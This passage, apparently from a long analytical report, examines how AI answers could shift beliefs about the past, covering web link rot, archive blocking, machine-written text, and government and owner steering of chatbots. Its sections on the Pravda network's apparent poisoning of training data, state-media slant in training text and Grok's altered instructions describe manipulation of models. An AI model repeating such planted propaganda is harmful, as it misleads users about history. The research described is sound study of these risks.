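Pariser's forecast had a plausible mechanism and a memorable example. It was influential enough that Barack Obama warned of people retreating into "bubbles" in his farewell address. But search engines turned out to personalize news very little, and reducing like-minded content on Facebook did not bring people's views closer together. Where experiments on real feeds did change attitudes, the average effects were small. Forecasts about chatbots also rest largely on mechanisms and examples, so anyone who expects chatbots to have much larger effects needs to explain why.

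But most of this research looked for political separation, and a measure of separation cannot detect a shift that both sides share. Let *L* and *R* be the average estimates that left-leaning and right-leaning people give for some past level. If AI answers move both by the same amount *m*, the gap between them stays the same:

(*R* + *m*) − (*L* + *m*) = *R* − *L*.

Suppose a river had 40 species of fish in 1950 and has 10 now. Left-leaning people estimate the 1950 number at 38, and right-leaning people at 32. After years of vague AI answers, both estimates fall by 10, to 28 and 22. The gap is still six species, so a study of polarization would find no change. But the two groups now perceive losses of 18 and 12 species, when the true loss is 30.

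The feed experiments compared people whose feeds were altered with people whose feeds were not, so they could have detected a shared shift in the attitudes they measured. Gauthier and colleagues did find a slant through this comparison. But the questions were mainly about parties, policies and current events, and the experiments lasted between a week and six months. Stray and colleagues suspect that the effects in their experiment had stopped growing by the end, since users typically adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. That estimate is based on how people use platforms, however, and beliefs about the past may change more slowly. Nyhan and colleagues say their design cannot capture effects that build up over years.

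The 2020 experiments also mostly took something away from long-time Facebook users. If reference points behave like the list of accounts that X users follow, removing the influence that shifted them will not shift them back. The long-term study proposed earlier has the same weakness, because it takes AI answers away from people who may have relied on them for years. If it found no difference between the groups, either AI answers had no effect or their effect could have become permanent. Researchers could distinguish these two explanations by also recruiting people who have never used AI answers and giving a random half of them access.

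## Whether the online record survives

If AI answers shift everyone's reference point in the same direction, only an older record can reveal the shift. For the past 30 years, much of that record has existed only on websites, whose owners can change or delete it. Pages were disappearing long before chatbots, but fear of AI companies has now led many publishers to block the archives that save them. Machine-written text also increasingly surrounds the older material.

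### How fast pages disappear

For the Pew Research Center study *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) tested how many web pages from the previous decade still existed. They sampled about 91,000 pages for each year from 2013 to 2023 from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies a large part of the web. In October and early November 2023, they used a program to try to open every page. Of the pages from 2013, 38% were gone. Across all years, 25% were gone: 16% had disappeared from sites that still worked, and 9% along with their whole site.

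Chapekis and colleagues counted a page as gone only if its domain no longer existed or its server returned one of nine error codes. This probably undercounts the losses, because some sites show a "page not found" message while their servers report that the page loaded normally. A few of the nine codes can also come from a temporary fault, which would lead to some overcounting.

If pages vanished at a constant rate, losing 38% in ten years would mean losing

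1 − 0.62^(1/10) ≈ 4.7%

a year, and half of all pages would be gone after about 14.5 years. But the losses come early. Pew found that 8% of the 2023 pages had gone after about six months and 22% of the 2021 pages after two and a half years, while a constant rate predicts about 2% and 11%. Later losses are slower. Pages from 2019 had lost 32%, only six points less than pages from 2013.

A mixture of short-lived and long-lived pages fits better. Suppose 30% of pages have a half-life of 18 months and the rest disappear at 1% a year. The share lost after *t* years is then

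1 − (0.3 × 0.5^(*t*/1.5) + 0.7 × 0.99^*t*),

which gives about 7% after six months, 22% after two and a half years and 37% after ten and a half. These parameters are chosen to match Pew's figures, and they still miss some of them. The mixture predicts a 33% loss for pages from 2017, but Pew found 26%, less than for pages from any of the next three years. The kinds of page that Common Crawl collected each year probably matter as well as their age.

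Earlier research also found that the loss of web pages slows over time. *Investigating the Change of Web Pages' Titles Over Time* (2009) cites a study in which half of a random set of pages disappeared in about two years, but few more disappeared once 67% were gone. An archive therefore has to copy most short-lived pages within a year or two, while a page that has lasted a decade will probably last a good while longer.

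### Pages that change without notice

Link rot happens when a web address no longer leads to any page. With content drift, the address still works but now shows different content.

*What the ephemerality of the Web means for your hyperlinks*, an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes how a Harvard Law School team used a program to test links in New York Times articles from 1996 to mid-2019. The program tried about 1.6 million links to specific pages on other sites and found that a quarter were dead. The share was higher for older links, at 6% for those from 2018, 43% for 2008 and 72% for 1998.

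The researchers then checked 4,500 of the working links by hand. Of these, 13% led to a page that no longer showed what the article had referred to. That share was 4% for links from 2019 and 25% for links from 2009. One article from 2008 linked to the web page of a New York City Council member, and the same address now shows whoever holds the seat. If 25% of links are dead and 13% of the other 75% lead to changed content, about 35% no longer lead to what the journalist saw.

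Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016), in *Scholarly Context Adrift*, found far more drift in web pages cited by scientific articles, partly because they used a stricter test. They looked for archived copies of each cited page from just before and just after the article's publication. If the two copies had identical text, the researchers assumed the article's author had seen that text and compared it with the live page in August 2015. Of the 241,091 references they could check this way, 76% pointed to pages that had changed.

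Under this test, even a new date at the foot of a page could count as a change. Only about 25% of pages cited in 2012 were unchanged three years later, but 60% to 70% were either unchanged or a close match. The rate of misleading drift is therefore well below 76%.

Jones and colleagues point out that readers who get an error message know something is missing, whereas readers who reach a changed page may take it for the original. Drift of this kind also makes the past look too much like the present. Suppose an article from 2009 links to a water company's page on sewage spills, and the company replaces the figures every year. A reader who follows the link in 2026 finds recent figures and may take them for those of 2009. This is the error the alarmed writers fear, but here it happens without AI. An AI search tool that retrieved the page could make the same mistake unless the page carried a clear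 date.

### How web archives work

The largest public defence against both problems is the Wayback Machine, run by the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library in San Francisco. It has been saving web pages since 1996, and the digital rights group EFF says it holds more than a trillion.

A web archive uses a crawler, a program that downloads a page, saves it with the date and time, and follows its links to more pages. Readers can later enter an address, choose a date and see the page as it was. If a page changes daily and the crawler visits monthly, the archive misses most versions. *Lost, But Preserved* (Alam and Graham, 2025) reports that the crawler also has trouble with paywalls, login pages and sites that rely heavily on code running in the reader's browser.

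Site owners can list the crawlers they want to keep out in a file called robots.txt, but the file is only a request. The Internet Archive used to follow such requests but announced in 2017 that it would stop, according to The Intercept (2023). To enforce the restriction, an owner can set the site's server to refuse the crawler, which is known as hard blocking.

Technical failures leave gaps too. The Wayback Machine collected 1.2 million snapshots of 100 major news homepages between January 1 and May 15, 2025, but only 148,628 in the next four and a half months, according to figures Gizmodo quotes from Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism. The average fell from about 89 snapshots a day per homepage to 11. That would still be a good record if the snapshots were spread evenly, but the Wayback Machine has none of Oregon Public Broadcasting's homepage from the day President Trump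 ordered the National Guard to Portland, according to The A.V. Club's *The Internet Archive has been archiving way less lately*.

For Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), the archive's researcher Sawood Alam looked up 5.4 million addresses from the Pew study in the Wayback Machine:

| | In the Wayback Machine | Not in the Wayback Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Page still works | 56% | 18% |
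| Page is dead | 16% | 10% |

About six in ten of the dead pages (16/26) survive as copies. The article's opening summary gives the rescued share of dead pages as roughly 15%, but that figure is a share of all pages, including live ones.

The overall result overstates how complete the Wayback Machine is, because the archive has imported recent data from Common Crawl, the source of Pew's sample. It had copies of only 38% of the dead pages from 2013. Since 38% of all pages from that year were dead, about 24% (0.38 × 0.62) were both dead and missing from the Wayback Machine. Smaller archives may hold some of them.

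Legal deposit laws require publishers to give copies of their books to national libraries, and some countries also apply these laws to websites. Since 2013, British law has let the deposit libraries copy British websites without asking permission, but readers generally have to visit a library building to see the copies. The United States has no equivalent law for websites in general.

Even when many archives hold a web page, one institution may hold most of the copies. Alam and Graham searched public archives for snapshots of the Smithsonian Institution's homepage and found about 19,000 in 11 collections. The Internet Archive held 88% of them through two services, the Wayback Machine and Archive-It. Relying on one institution is risky. An attack took the Wayback Machine offline for several days in October 2024, and an attack on the British Library in October 2023 closed the UK Web Archive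 to the public for more than a year.

### The dispute over the Wayback Machine

In January 2026, Nieman Lab reported that major publishers had begun blocking the Internet Archive's crawlers because they feared AI companies would take their articles from its collections. Its journalists examined the robots.txt files of 1,167 news sites and found that 241 barred at least one crawler they associated with the archive. USA Today Co. owned about 80% of those 241 sites. *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) reported that the total had reached 382 by May, including 342 local news sites.

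The increase is probably smaller than these totals suggest. For the May count, Deck and Tameez added sites from outside the original list and searched for more crawler names. They also kept one name that the Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, says the archive does not use. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) cites a count of 23 major news sites that depends entirely on another name Graham says is not the archive's. If the archive ignores robots.txt, as it said it would, some of these entries may have no effect, so the counts are better evidence of what publishers want than of what the archive can no longer save.

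Publishers argue that the archive makes their articles easy to copy. Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive* reports that Robert Hahn, the Guardian's head of licensing, said AI companies want structured databases and that the archive's API, which lets programs request data, "would have been an obvious place" to get one. Hahn considered the Wayback Machine less risky. The Guardian keeps its articles out of both, but Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* notes that the newspaper's regional homepages and topic pages remain in the Wayback Machine.

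The New York Times went further and hard-blocked the crawlers, objecting that the Wayback Machine gives AI companies and others free access to its work without permission. It also said others use its archived articles to compete with it, but would not say whether it had documented any cases, according to Gadget Review's *23 Major News Sites Have Blocked the Wayback Machine*. Free copies also make it harder for publishers to sell licences like the one the Times sold Amazon in 2025 to use its journalism for AI.

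Their fear has some basis. In 2023, the Washington Post analysed C4, a dataset Google had used to train language models, and found that the Wayback Machine was among the 200 most heavily represented of its 15 million sites. The same year, an AI company's bulk requests for out-of-copyright texts briefly knocked the Internet Archive offline. But C4 came from Common Crawl, so its contents do not show that an AI company took news directly from the archive. No publisher had confirmed to Nieman Lab that this had happened to its work.

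Graham calls the Wayback Machine "collateral damage" in a conflict between publishers and AI companies. The Internet Archive limits how fast programs can download pages and watches for scraping, and its terms allow use only for scholarship and research. In *A Thank You to Journalists Supporting the Wayback Machine*, Graham (2026) thanked the hundreds of journalists who had signed a public letter of support. One signatory, B.J. Mendelson, covers a part of New York State where many papers have closed, and relies on archived copies of their articles.

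Neither the publishers nor the Internet Archive has a complete answer. As The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* points out, the archive's intentions do not determine what third parties might do with its data. But without an independent copy, no one can prove that a publisher removed a quotation or softened a claim after publication. USA Today used the Wayback Machine to investigate immigration detention policy while its owner was blocking the archive's crawlers.

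Critics such as the EFF argue that blocking the archive will not stop AI companies, which have other ways to obtain articles. Publishers can reply that they are closing those routes as well. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found that reputable news sites were much more likely than misinformation sites to name AI crawlers in robots.txt. As a result, if AI companies respect the file, their models will learn about recent events from worse sources.

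Figures from Pew and the Internet Archive give a rough idea of how much could be lost if sites block the Wayback Machine. Of the pages from 2013, 38% were no longer online about a decade later, but archived copies reduced the share lost completely to 24%. If the Wayback Machine had been unable to copy any of them, that share could have been 38%. News pages may disappear more or less often than the average page, and snapshots taken before a block can remain available. Commercial databases also keep the text of many large newspapers, so the Times is unlikely to vanish, but a small local site is at greater risk. When VICE stopped publishing on its website, the Internet Archive made special crawls to save its articles, according to Nieman Reports' *Saving the First Draft of History*. The Archive could not do this for a site that had hard-blocked it.

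Much of this loss is avoidable because an archive can save a page without showing it to the public. It could copy articles now and keep them closed for ten years, much as British libraries already restrict where people can read archived sites. That would protect most of an article's commercial value and still give historians the original, but publishers would have to trust the archive's security.

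Slashdot's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking the Internet Archive* reports that the Internet Archive and two journalism organizations also aim to train 300 newsrooms in digital preservation by the end of 2027. The training should reduce accidental losses, but a publisher that holds the only copy can still alter it. By late June 2026, a related argument had reached the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. A Techdirt article by Tori Noble accused some companies of trying to write their business models into the task force's rules for automated access.

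### Machine-written text among the records

AI can also make surviving records harder to find. In 2025, the search-marketing firm Graphite ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl. The share it classed as mainly machine-written rose steeply after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and then levelled off at around half of new articles.

Detectors make mistakes, and their effect on such estimates is easy to calculate. If a detector wrongly flags a share *a* of human-written articles and misses a share *b* of machine-written ones, and it flags a share *F* of all articles, the true machine-written share is

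*p* = (*F* − *a*)/(1 − *a* − *b*).

Graphite found that the detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT as machine-written and missed 0.6% of the articles Graphite had generated with GPT-4o. At those error rates, if the detector flags 50% of articles, about 48% are machine-written. But people often edit machine-written text, which makes it harder to detect. If the detector missed 30% of machine-written articles, the true share would be about 70%.

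How a study defines machine-written text matters at least as much. Ahrefs, another search-marketing firm, found some machine-written text in 74% of 900,000 new pages from April 2025, but only 2.5% were entirely machine-written. Wikipedia seemed much less affected in August 2024. Creston Brooks and colleagues flagged about 5% of new English articles from that month. They set their detectors to wrongly flag 1% of older articles, so up to a fifth of the flagged articles could have been false alarms.

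These figures count what people publish, not what they read. Graphite found that 86% of the articles that ranked in Google Search were human-written. Machine-written text can also be accurate, and adding it to the web does not delete older pages. For someone researching the 1990s, the main risk is that hundreds of recent summaries will outrank the one page from that decade.

Experiments support Yasseri's worry that training models on earlier models' output favours whatever is already common. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that models repeatedly trained this way first lose the rare parts of the original data and eventually produce nonsense. A reference point often depends on rare material. For example, a single harbour ledger may hold the only figures for a town's catch.

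The outcome depends on whether developers keep the original text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the old data in each round with adding to it. In their simplest mathematical model, error grows in proportion to the number of rounds *n* if new text replaces old. If developers keep everything, error grows in proportion to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error is ten times its first-round level in one case and about 1.55 times in the other. Real training is messier, because developers filter their data and can favour some sources. Still, the result suggests that keeping old text matters more than keeping all machine-written text out.

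AI-generated text makes dated archives more valuable. A page that displays the date 2015 might contain text from ChatGPT, but a snapshot archived in 2015 cannot. Some programmers compare text archived before ChatGPT to low-background steel, which scientists use in sensitive instruments because it was made before nuclear tests added radioactive particles to the air.

Fewer people may also be visiting sites where they can check a claim. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human visits to Wikipedia over the preceding months were about 8% lower than a year earlier. It had improved its bot detection after finding that much of an apparent surge in traffic from Brazil came from bots. The foundation attributed the decline to AI answers in search results and a shift toward social video, but its figures can't show how much each contributed.

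Wikipedia's record of past edits stays intact when visits fall, but the Wikimedia Foundation worries that fewer visitors will mean fewer volunteers and donors to maintain the site. Some of the sources its articles cite are already no longer online. Chapekis and colleagues found at least one dead link in the references of 54% of English Wikipedia pages. Volunteers' software has repaired more than 30 million broken links across Wikipedia and related sites, many by pointing them to the Wayback Machine.

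### Which losses are permanent

A loss is permanent only when the last copy disappears, and that is hard to establish. Jones and colleagues wrote that 18% of the references in their study had left no trace, but they had shown only that the live page was gone and that no archived copy provably matched the original. Imperfect copies of some may exist. Deletion can also be temporary. Chapekis and colleagues followed tweets in spring 2023 and found that 18% were unavailable at the end of the study, but 6% of all the tweets had disappeared and come back at some point, perhaps because a user had temporarily made an account private.

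The clearest permanent losses are dead pages that nobody copied and versions of live pages that their owners overwrote between snapshots. No later agreement between publishers and archives can recover those. Paywalls, reading-room rules, poor search rankings and falling visits to Wikipedia only make a record harder to reach. That can still shift reference points, but a historian or a better search tool can undo the harm. Blocking a crawler causes a permanent loss only if the page changes or disappears before anyone else saves it.

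Some kinds of online material are more likely to disappear than others. *The Dawn of Today's Popular Domains* (2017), which studied 18 years of the archived German web, found that 73% of pages on shopping sites died within their first year. By contrast, *The Rise of Open Science* (2023) found problems with only about 15% of the links to data and methods in scientific papers from 2011. Prices, menus, bus timetables and job adverts show what was ordinary, but few people think to save them while they are current. Someone in 2050 who wants to know how people lived in 2013 may find that year's research data easier to recover than the prices of everyday goods.

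## How governments and owners steer what models say about the past

The companies that build and run chatbots decide much of what appears in the answers, and governments can give those companies orders. A record can therefore survive online and still never reach the people who ask about it. Governments burned files and retouched photographs long before AI, but steering a chatbot changes the account people read without altering the original record.

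### Five points of control

Someone who wants to change a chatbot's account of the past can act at five points:

| Point | What someone can change | How an outsider might detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Which accounts fill the web | Search open training collections, or test whether a model can complete phrases typical of state media |
| Filtering | Which sites and passages developers discard | Usually impossible unless developers publish their rules |
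| Tuning | Which answers developers reward | Run a downloaded copy of the model without the company's filters |
| Instructions and search | What the model receives along with each question | Read published instructions, or compare the company's app with a bare copy |
| Output blocking | Which finished answers reach the user | Watch for error messages and vanishing text |

Output blocking is the easiest form of steering to detect. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) describes a test in which nine models answered questions about feminism in China. In two cases, text appeared on the screen and then vanished.

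A model's displayed reasoning can also reveal steering. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (*Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, 2025) asked the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model about 646 topics that Chinese censors had suppressed. For 12 topics, the service returned an error or a blank reply. For another 72, the reasoning used key words from the topic but the final answer used none. Neither problem occurred with 20 topics unrelated to China. Checking for key words is a crude test, since an answer can discuss an event without naming it.

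When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the company's external filters and instructions no longer apply, so any remaining steering is in the model itself. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found that R1 still censored its answers when run this way. They collected about 10,000 English prompts that R1 censored but American models did not flag as harmful. R1 answered 97.3% of them with a stock statement favourable to China and openly refused the other 2.7%. Because they included only prompts that R1 censored, these figures describe the form of the censorship, not how common it is.

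*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot tell whether a closed model's behaviour comes from the model or from a separate filter.

Filtering training text is the hardest method to detect because nobody outside the company can see which pages are missing, though some developers disclose it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the builders of a European model filtered Russian-language text on topics where Russian law suppresses dissent. They wanted to keep out propaganda, but users of the model cannot easily tell what else the filter removed.

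### What Chinese rules require

China has the most detailed rules. Its Interim Measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes Article 4, which requires AI to uphold "core socialist values". The article also bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before launch.

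Other laws deal with history directly. China's 2018 Law on the Protection of Heroes and Martyrs forbids distorting or denying the deeds of people the state honours as heroes and martyrs. Since 2021 the Criminal Law has punished insulting or slandering them with up to three years in prison. Both laws apply whether or not anyone uses AI.

A national standard that took effect in November 2025 sets numerical requirements for the general duties. Under the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), companies should reject any source if more than 5% of its sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy". They should keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and update it weekly. They also need at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer.

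The standard requires that the questions a chatbot should answer include some on Chinese history and heroic martyrs. A company's chatbot therefore has to give an account of the past that stays within the law, rather than refuse to discuss it. The standard's risk categories name no particular events, which gives companies a reason to be cautious. CSET, the American research centre that published the English translation, says it is unclear how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts.

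### Tests on Tiananmen and other subjects

On June 3 and 4, 1989, Chinese troops crushed pro-democracy protests centred on Tiananmen Square in Beijing, killing hundreds and perhaps thousands of people. China's censors have suppressed public discussion of the killings ever since, so questions about them are a common test for censorship in Chinese models.

Radio Free Asia's *Lessons from testing AI on the truth of Tiananmen* (2025) describes a small test in which DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie refused to discuss 1989, even when the testers asked how a parent might avoid the subject with a daughter. Ernie answered a question about the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's violent political campaign of 1966 to 1976, but followed the official line. Radio Free Asia, a US government-funded broadcaster, published the test as an opinion piece.

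In a much larger test, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, while the other five refused less than 3% of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

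The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology cannot fully explain the gap on sensitive ones. The Chinese model that refused least was also the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect. That is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but the model also came out of academic research, which could explain why it refused less.

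Most of the models Pan and Xu tested date from 2023, and newer Chinese models vary a good deal. In a one-question demonstration by the AI company Opper, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1 described the events of 1989, while DeepSeek V4 Pro refused to answer. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reports that Alibaba's Qwen has "no memory of Tiananmen Square". But in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, and the answer began with "Yes".

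In a larger test covering 967 sensitive topics, the German company Aleph Alpha found that models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers only 17% to 41% of the time, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). Aleph Alpha also develops AI models, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

A model's answers can also depend on the language of the question. In late 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Russian models show a similar pattern. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that GigaChat and YandexGPT very often refused to answer questions about political figures when asked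 in Russian. Some of those refusals may have occurred only because the model did not recognize the person.

Researchers can separate political steering from general caution by changing one detail in a request. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that differed only in whether they were set in China, a foreign country or an invented place. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China. In Chinese, they more often changed the subject instead of refusing. The researchers add that a restriction built into a model is present in every copy, whereas a filter on a company's servers affects only that company's service.

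Programmers have altered downloadable Chinese models so that they stop refusing to answer, but this does not necessarily remove the official point of view. *Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, reports that such "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek still gave answers that followed Chinese government guidance. The study also examined models from ten companies, including some that had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of that guidance. It was qualitative, had Swedish government funding, and gives little idea of how often such answers occur.

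An official-sounding answer affects what people consider normal more than a refusal does. If someone asks about 1989 and gets a smooth paragraph about stability and progress, they may not realize that anything is missing, whereas they would at least learn from an error message that the subject is sensitive.

### State media in the training text

A government can also influence models it does not regulate, because developers train them on web text, which can include state media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared an open collection of Chinese web text with articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the collection, shared long passages with those articles, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or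 institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Other sites had copied the rest, so a developer who excluded every official site would still fail to filter out most of them.

To test whether such text changes a model, Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, on more of it. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. The researchers also compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government in 75% of comparisons about China, but in only about half of those about other subjects.

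The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries, commercial models tended to describe governments more favourably in the local language where the press was less free. This is a correlation, and Waight and colleagues acknowledge that the results of each of their studies could have other explanations. They asked the models about leaders, institutions and political systems, so the results are only indirect evidence of how models describe the past.

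Independent publishers may be making the imbalance worse by blocking AI crawlers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examined pages from state-funded and state-run media in a widely used collection of English web text. Outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of those pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Both figures use 2025 classifications, which count the US government's foreign broadcasters as controlled. With 2022 classifications, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

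These percentages are shares of state media of every kind, which made up only 0.36% of the collection in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025, so they don't show that propaganda has flooded the web. Controlled outlets' share of all pages rose only from about 0.14% (0.39 × 0.36%) to 0.18% (0.93 × 0.19%), while the share from independent public broadcasters fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. Li and colleagues attribute the steep change after mid-2024 mainly to publishers that opted out of web crawling.

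State media are much more prominent in some smaller languages. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages in a multilingual collection, compared with 0.2% of the Chinese pages. Models have few other sources to learn from in those languages, and people who want to check the models' answers have few other sources to consult.

### The Pravda sites

Some propaganda may be meant for machines to read. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed designed to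 influence chatbots more than people.

Researchers disagree about how well this works. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Researchers in Manchester and Bern later gave 13 prompts to four chatbots. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to the University of Technology Sydney's website (UTS, 2025). Most answers that mentioned these sites included a warning that the information was disputed or unverified.

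The two tests used different prompts and chatbots, so both results could be right. NewsGuard chose claims it already knew the network had spread and phrased some prompts as a propagandist would. The Manchester and Bern researchers think chatbots cite these sites mainly when little reliable information is available, not because the network has corrupted their training. Riddle reports that another research group reached a similar conclusion and found that the topic of a question mattered much more than its language.

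Most of these claims were about the war in Ukraine. Obscure historical subjects could be more vulnerable, but propagandists would have less reason to target them.

### Orders from Washington

President Trump signed two orders in 2025 that bear on accounts of the past. The July order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", covers language models that federal agencies buy. Its stated aim is truthful and ideologically neutral AI. It requires models to prioritize historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty, and it bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments. Its main example of ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, a choice that critics see as partisan in itself.

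The order also criticizes a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. Google had suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people in February 2024 after users publicized such pictures, including some that showed America's founders as people of colour. The pictures were historically wrong, and the error came from Google's own attempt to show a wider range of people.

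Companies can comply with the order partly by disclosing their models' instructions, which could make some steering easier to detect. No one knows whether the order has changed any answers about history. To find out, researchers would need answers saved before July 2025, and companies have since replaced most of the models they offered then.

The March order, "Restoring Truth and Sanity to American History", covers the Smithsonian museums and federal historic sites and does not mention AI. Its stated aim is to remove ideology and emphasize the country's achievements. In January 2026 the National Park Service took down panels in Philadelphia about people George Washington enslaved. The next month a federal judge ordered the panels' return, and the government appealed. The order could affect chatbots indirectly if agencies rewrite web pages that models learn from or search. How much this has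 happened is also unknown.

### Owners and their rules

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, in October 2025. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) reports that Musk presented it as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he called politically biased. xAI's model, Grok, writes and revises the articles and chooses their citations. Readers can suggest corrections but cannot edit articles directly.

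*What did Elon change?* (2025) found that much of Grokipedia's text closely followed Wikipedia's, but that Grokipedia cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable. Its articles about elected officials and controversial subjects differed most from Wikipedia's. Judging Grokipedia by Wikipedia's list of reliable sources favours Wikipedia, but the list is public and people can challenge it. It is not known how far Grokipedia has changed its readers' views of the past or other chatbots' answers.

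An owner can also change answers overnight. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. It also expressed doubt that the Nazis had killed six million Jews. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions and began publishing those instructions. Users noticed within hours because the answers were so strange, but they probably would not have noticed a small change of emphasis in answers about the 1950s.

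Other American companies publish rules for disputed subjects. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to describe the significant views fairly and to give more weight to those with better evidence. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for even-handedness without false balance. Outsiders can use these documents to check whether a model's answers match the company's stated aims, but the documents don't show how well the training worked or who decides when a historical question is settled.

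Models still differ despite such rules. For *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and judged how positive the descriptions were. They found significant differences between models from different parts of the world, and among the American models on progressive values.

### Steering compared with accident

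Deliberate steering tends to cause large distortions on a few subjects, while unintended bias tends to cause small ones on many. Suppose a government steers 2% of a chatbot's answers about the past, and each steered answer shifts readers' sense of what was normal by 40 points on a 100-point scale. Averaged over all answers, the shift is 0.8 points. An accidental bias of 2 points in 60% of answers would cause a larger average shift, of 1.2 points. But on the subjects it steered, the government would move readers 20 times as far as the accidental bias would.

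In China, deliberate steering probably matters more than accidental distortion for events like those of 1989. China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023, one regulator oversees all domestic services, and few people under 40 remember the protests. But chatbots may not have shifted the reference point much themselves. Censors had already kept the killings out of newspapers and schoolbooks for more than 30 years, so chatbots are mostly preserving an existing gap.

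Where people can use many chatbots and sources, unintended bias probably has more influence than deliberate steering. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook et al., 2026) tested models on 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. The models generally gave the factual account when asked neutral questions, but were much more likely to give a revisionist one when users pushed for it. A user's existing beliefs may therefore do more harm than an owner's instructions. None of this research measured what readers came to regard as normal, and earlier experiments found that deliberately slanted history summaries shifted opinions only slightly.

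Steering and accident can also overlap. When an American company unknowingly trains a model on text that Chinese officials scripted, the slant is deliberate on the government's part but not on the company's.

Competition helps when users can see a distortion and switch to another model. If a Chinese model won't answer questions about 1989, foreign customers have a reason to choose one that will. Competition helps much less with omissions that nobody notices, which rival chatbots can share. Colville and colleagues report that 39% of the modified models that appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in the first half of 2025 were based on Qwen. Companies that build on Chinese models often have no legal duty to say so, so someone who checks one chatbot against another may unknowingly be consulting the same underlying model.

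Competing models from different countries can also be biased in the same direction. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticize restrictive leaders around the world.

Competing slants do not necessarily cancel out. Li and colleagues had four older models answer questions about disputed territories after searching state media. When the models searched only one country's media, their answers moved toward that country's claims. When they searched the media of every country involved, their answers became more consistent across languages but agreed less with Wikipedia about who controlled the territory.

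## Whether language models can measure social change without drifting

Researchers track social change with the same language models that companies use in chatbots, so when a company retunes a chatbot, it also alters a measuring instrument. The new model may label the same speeches differently from the old one, a problem called instrument drift. Researchers who don't notice it can report a trend that never happened or miss a real one.

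### Labelling decades of text

Researchers start with a codebook, written instructions that define each category and explain how to treat doubtful cases. They give a model the codebook and one text at a time, and the model labels each text. They then measure social change by tracking the share of texts with a certain label in each year or decade.

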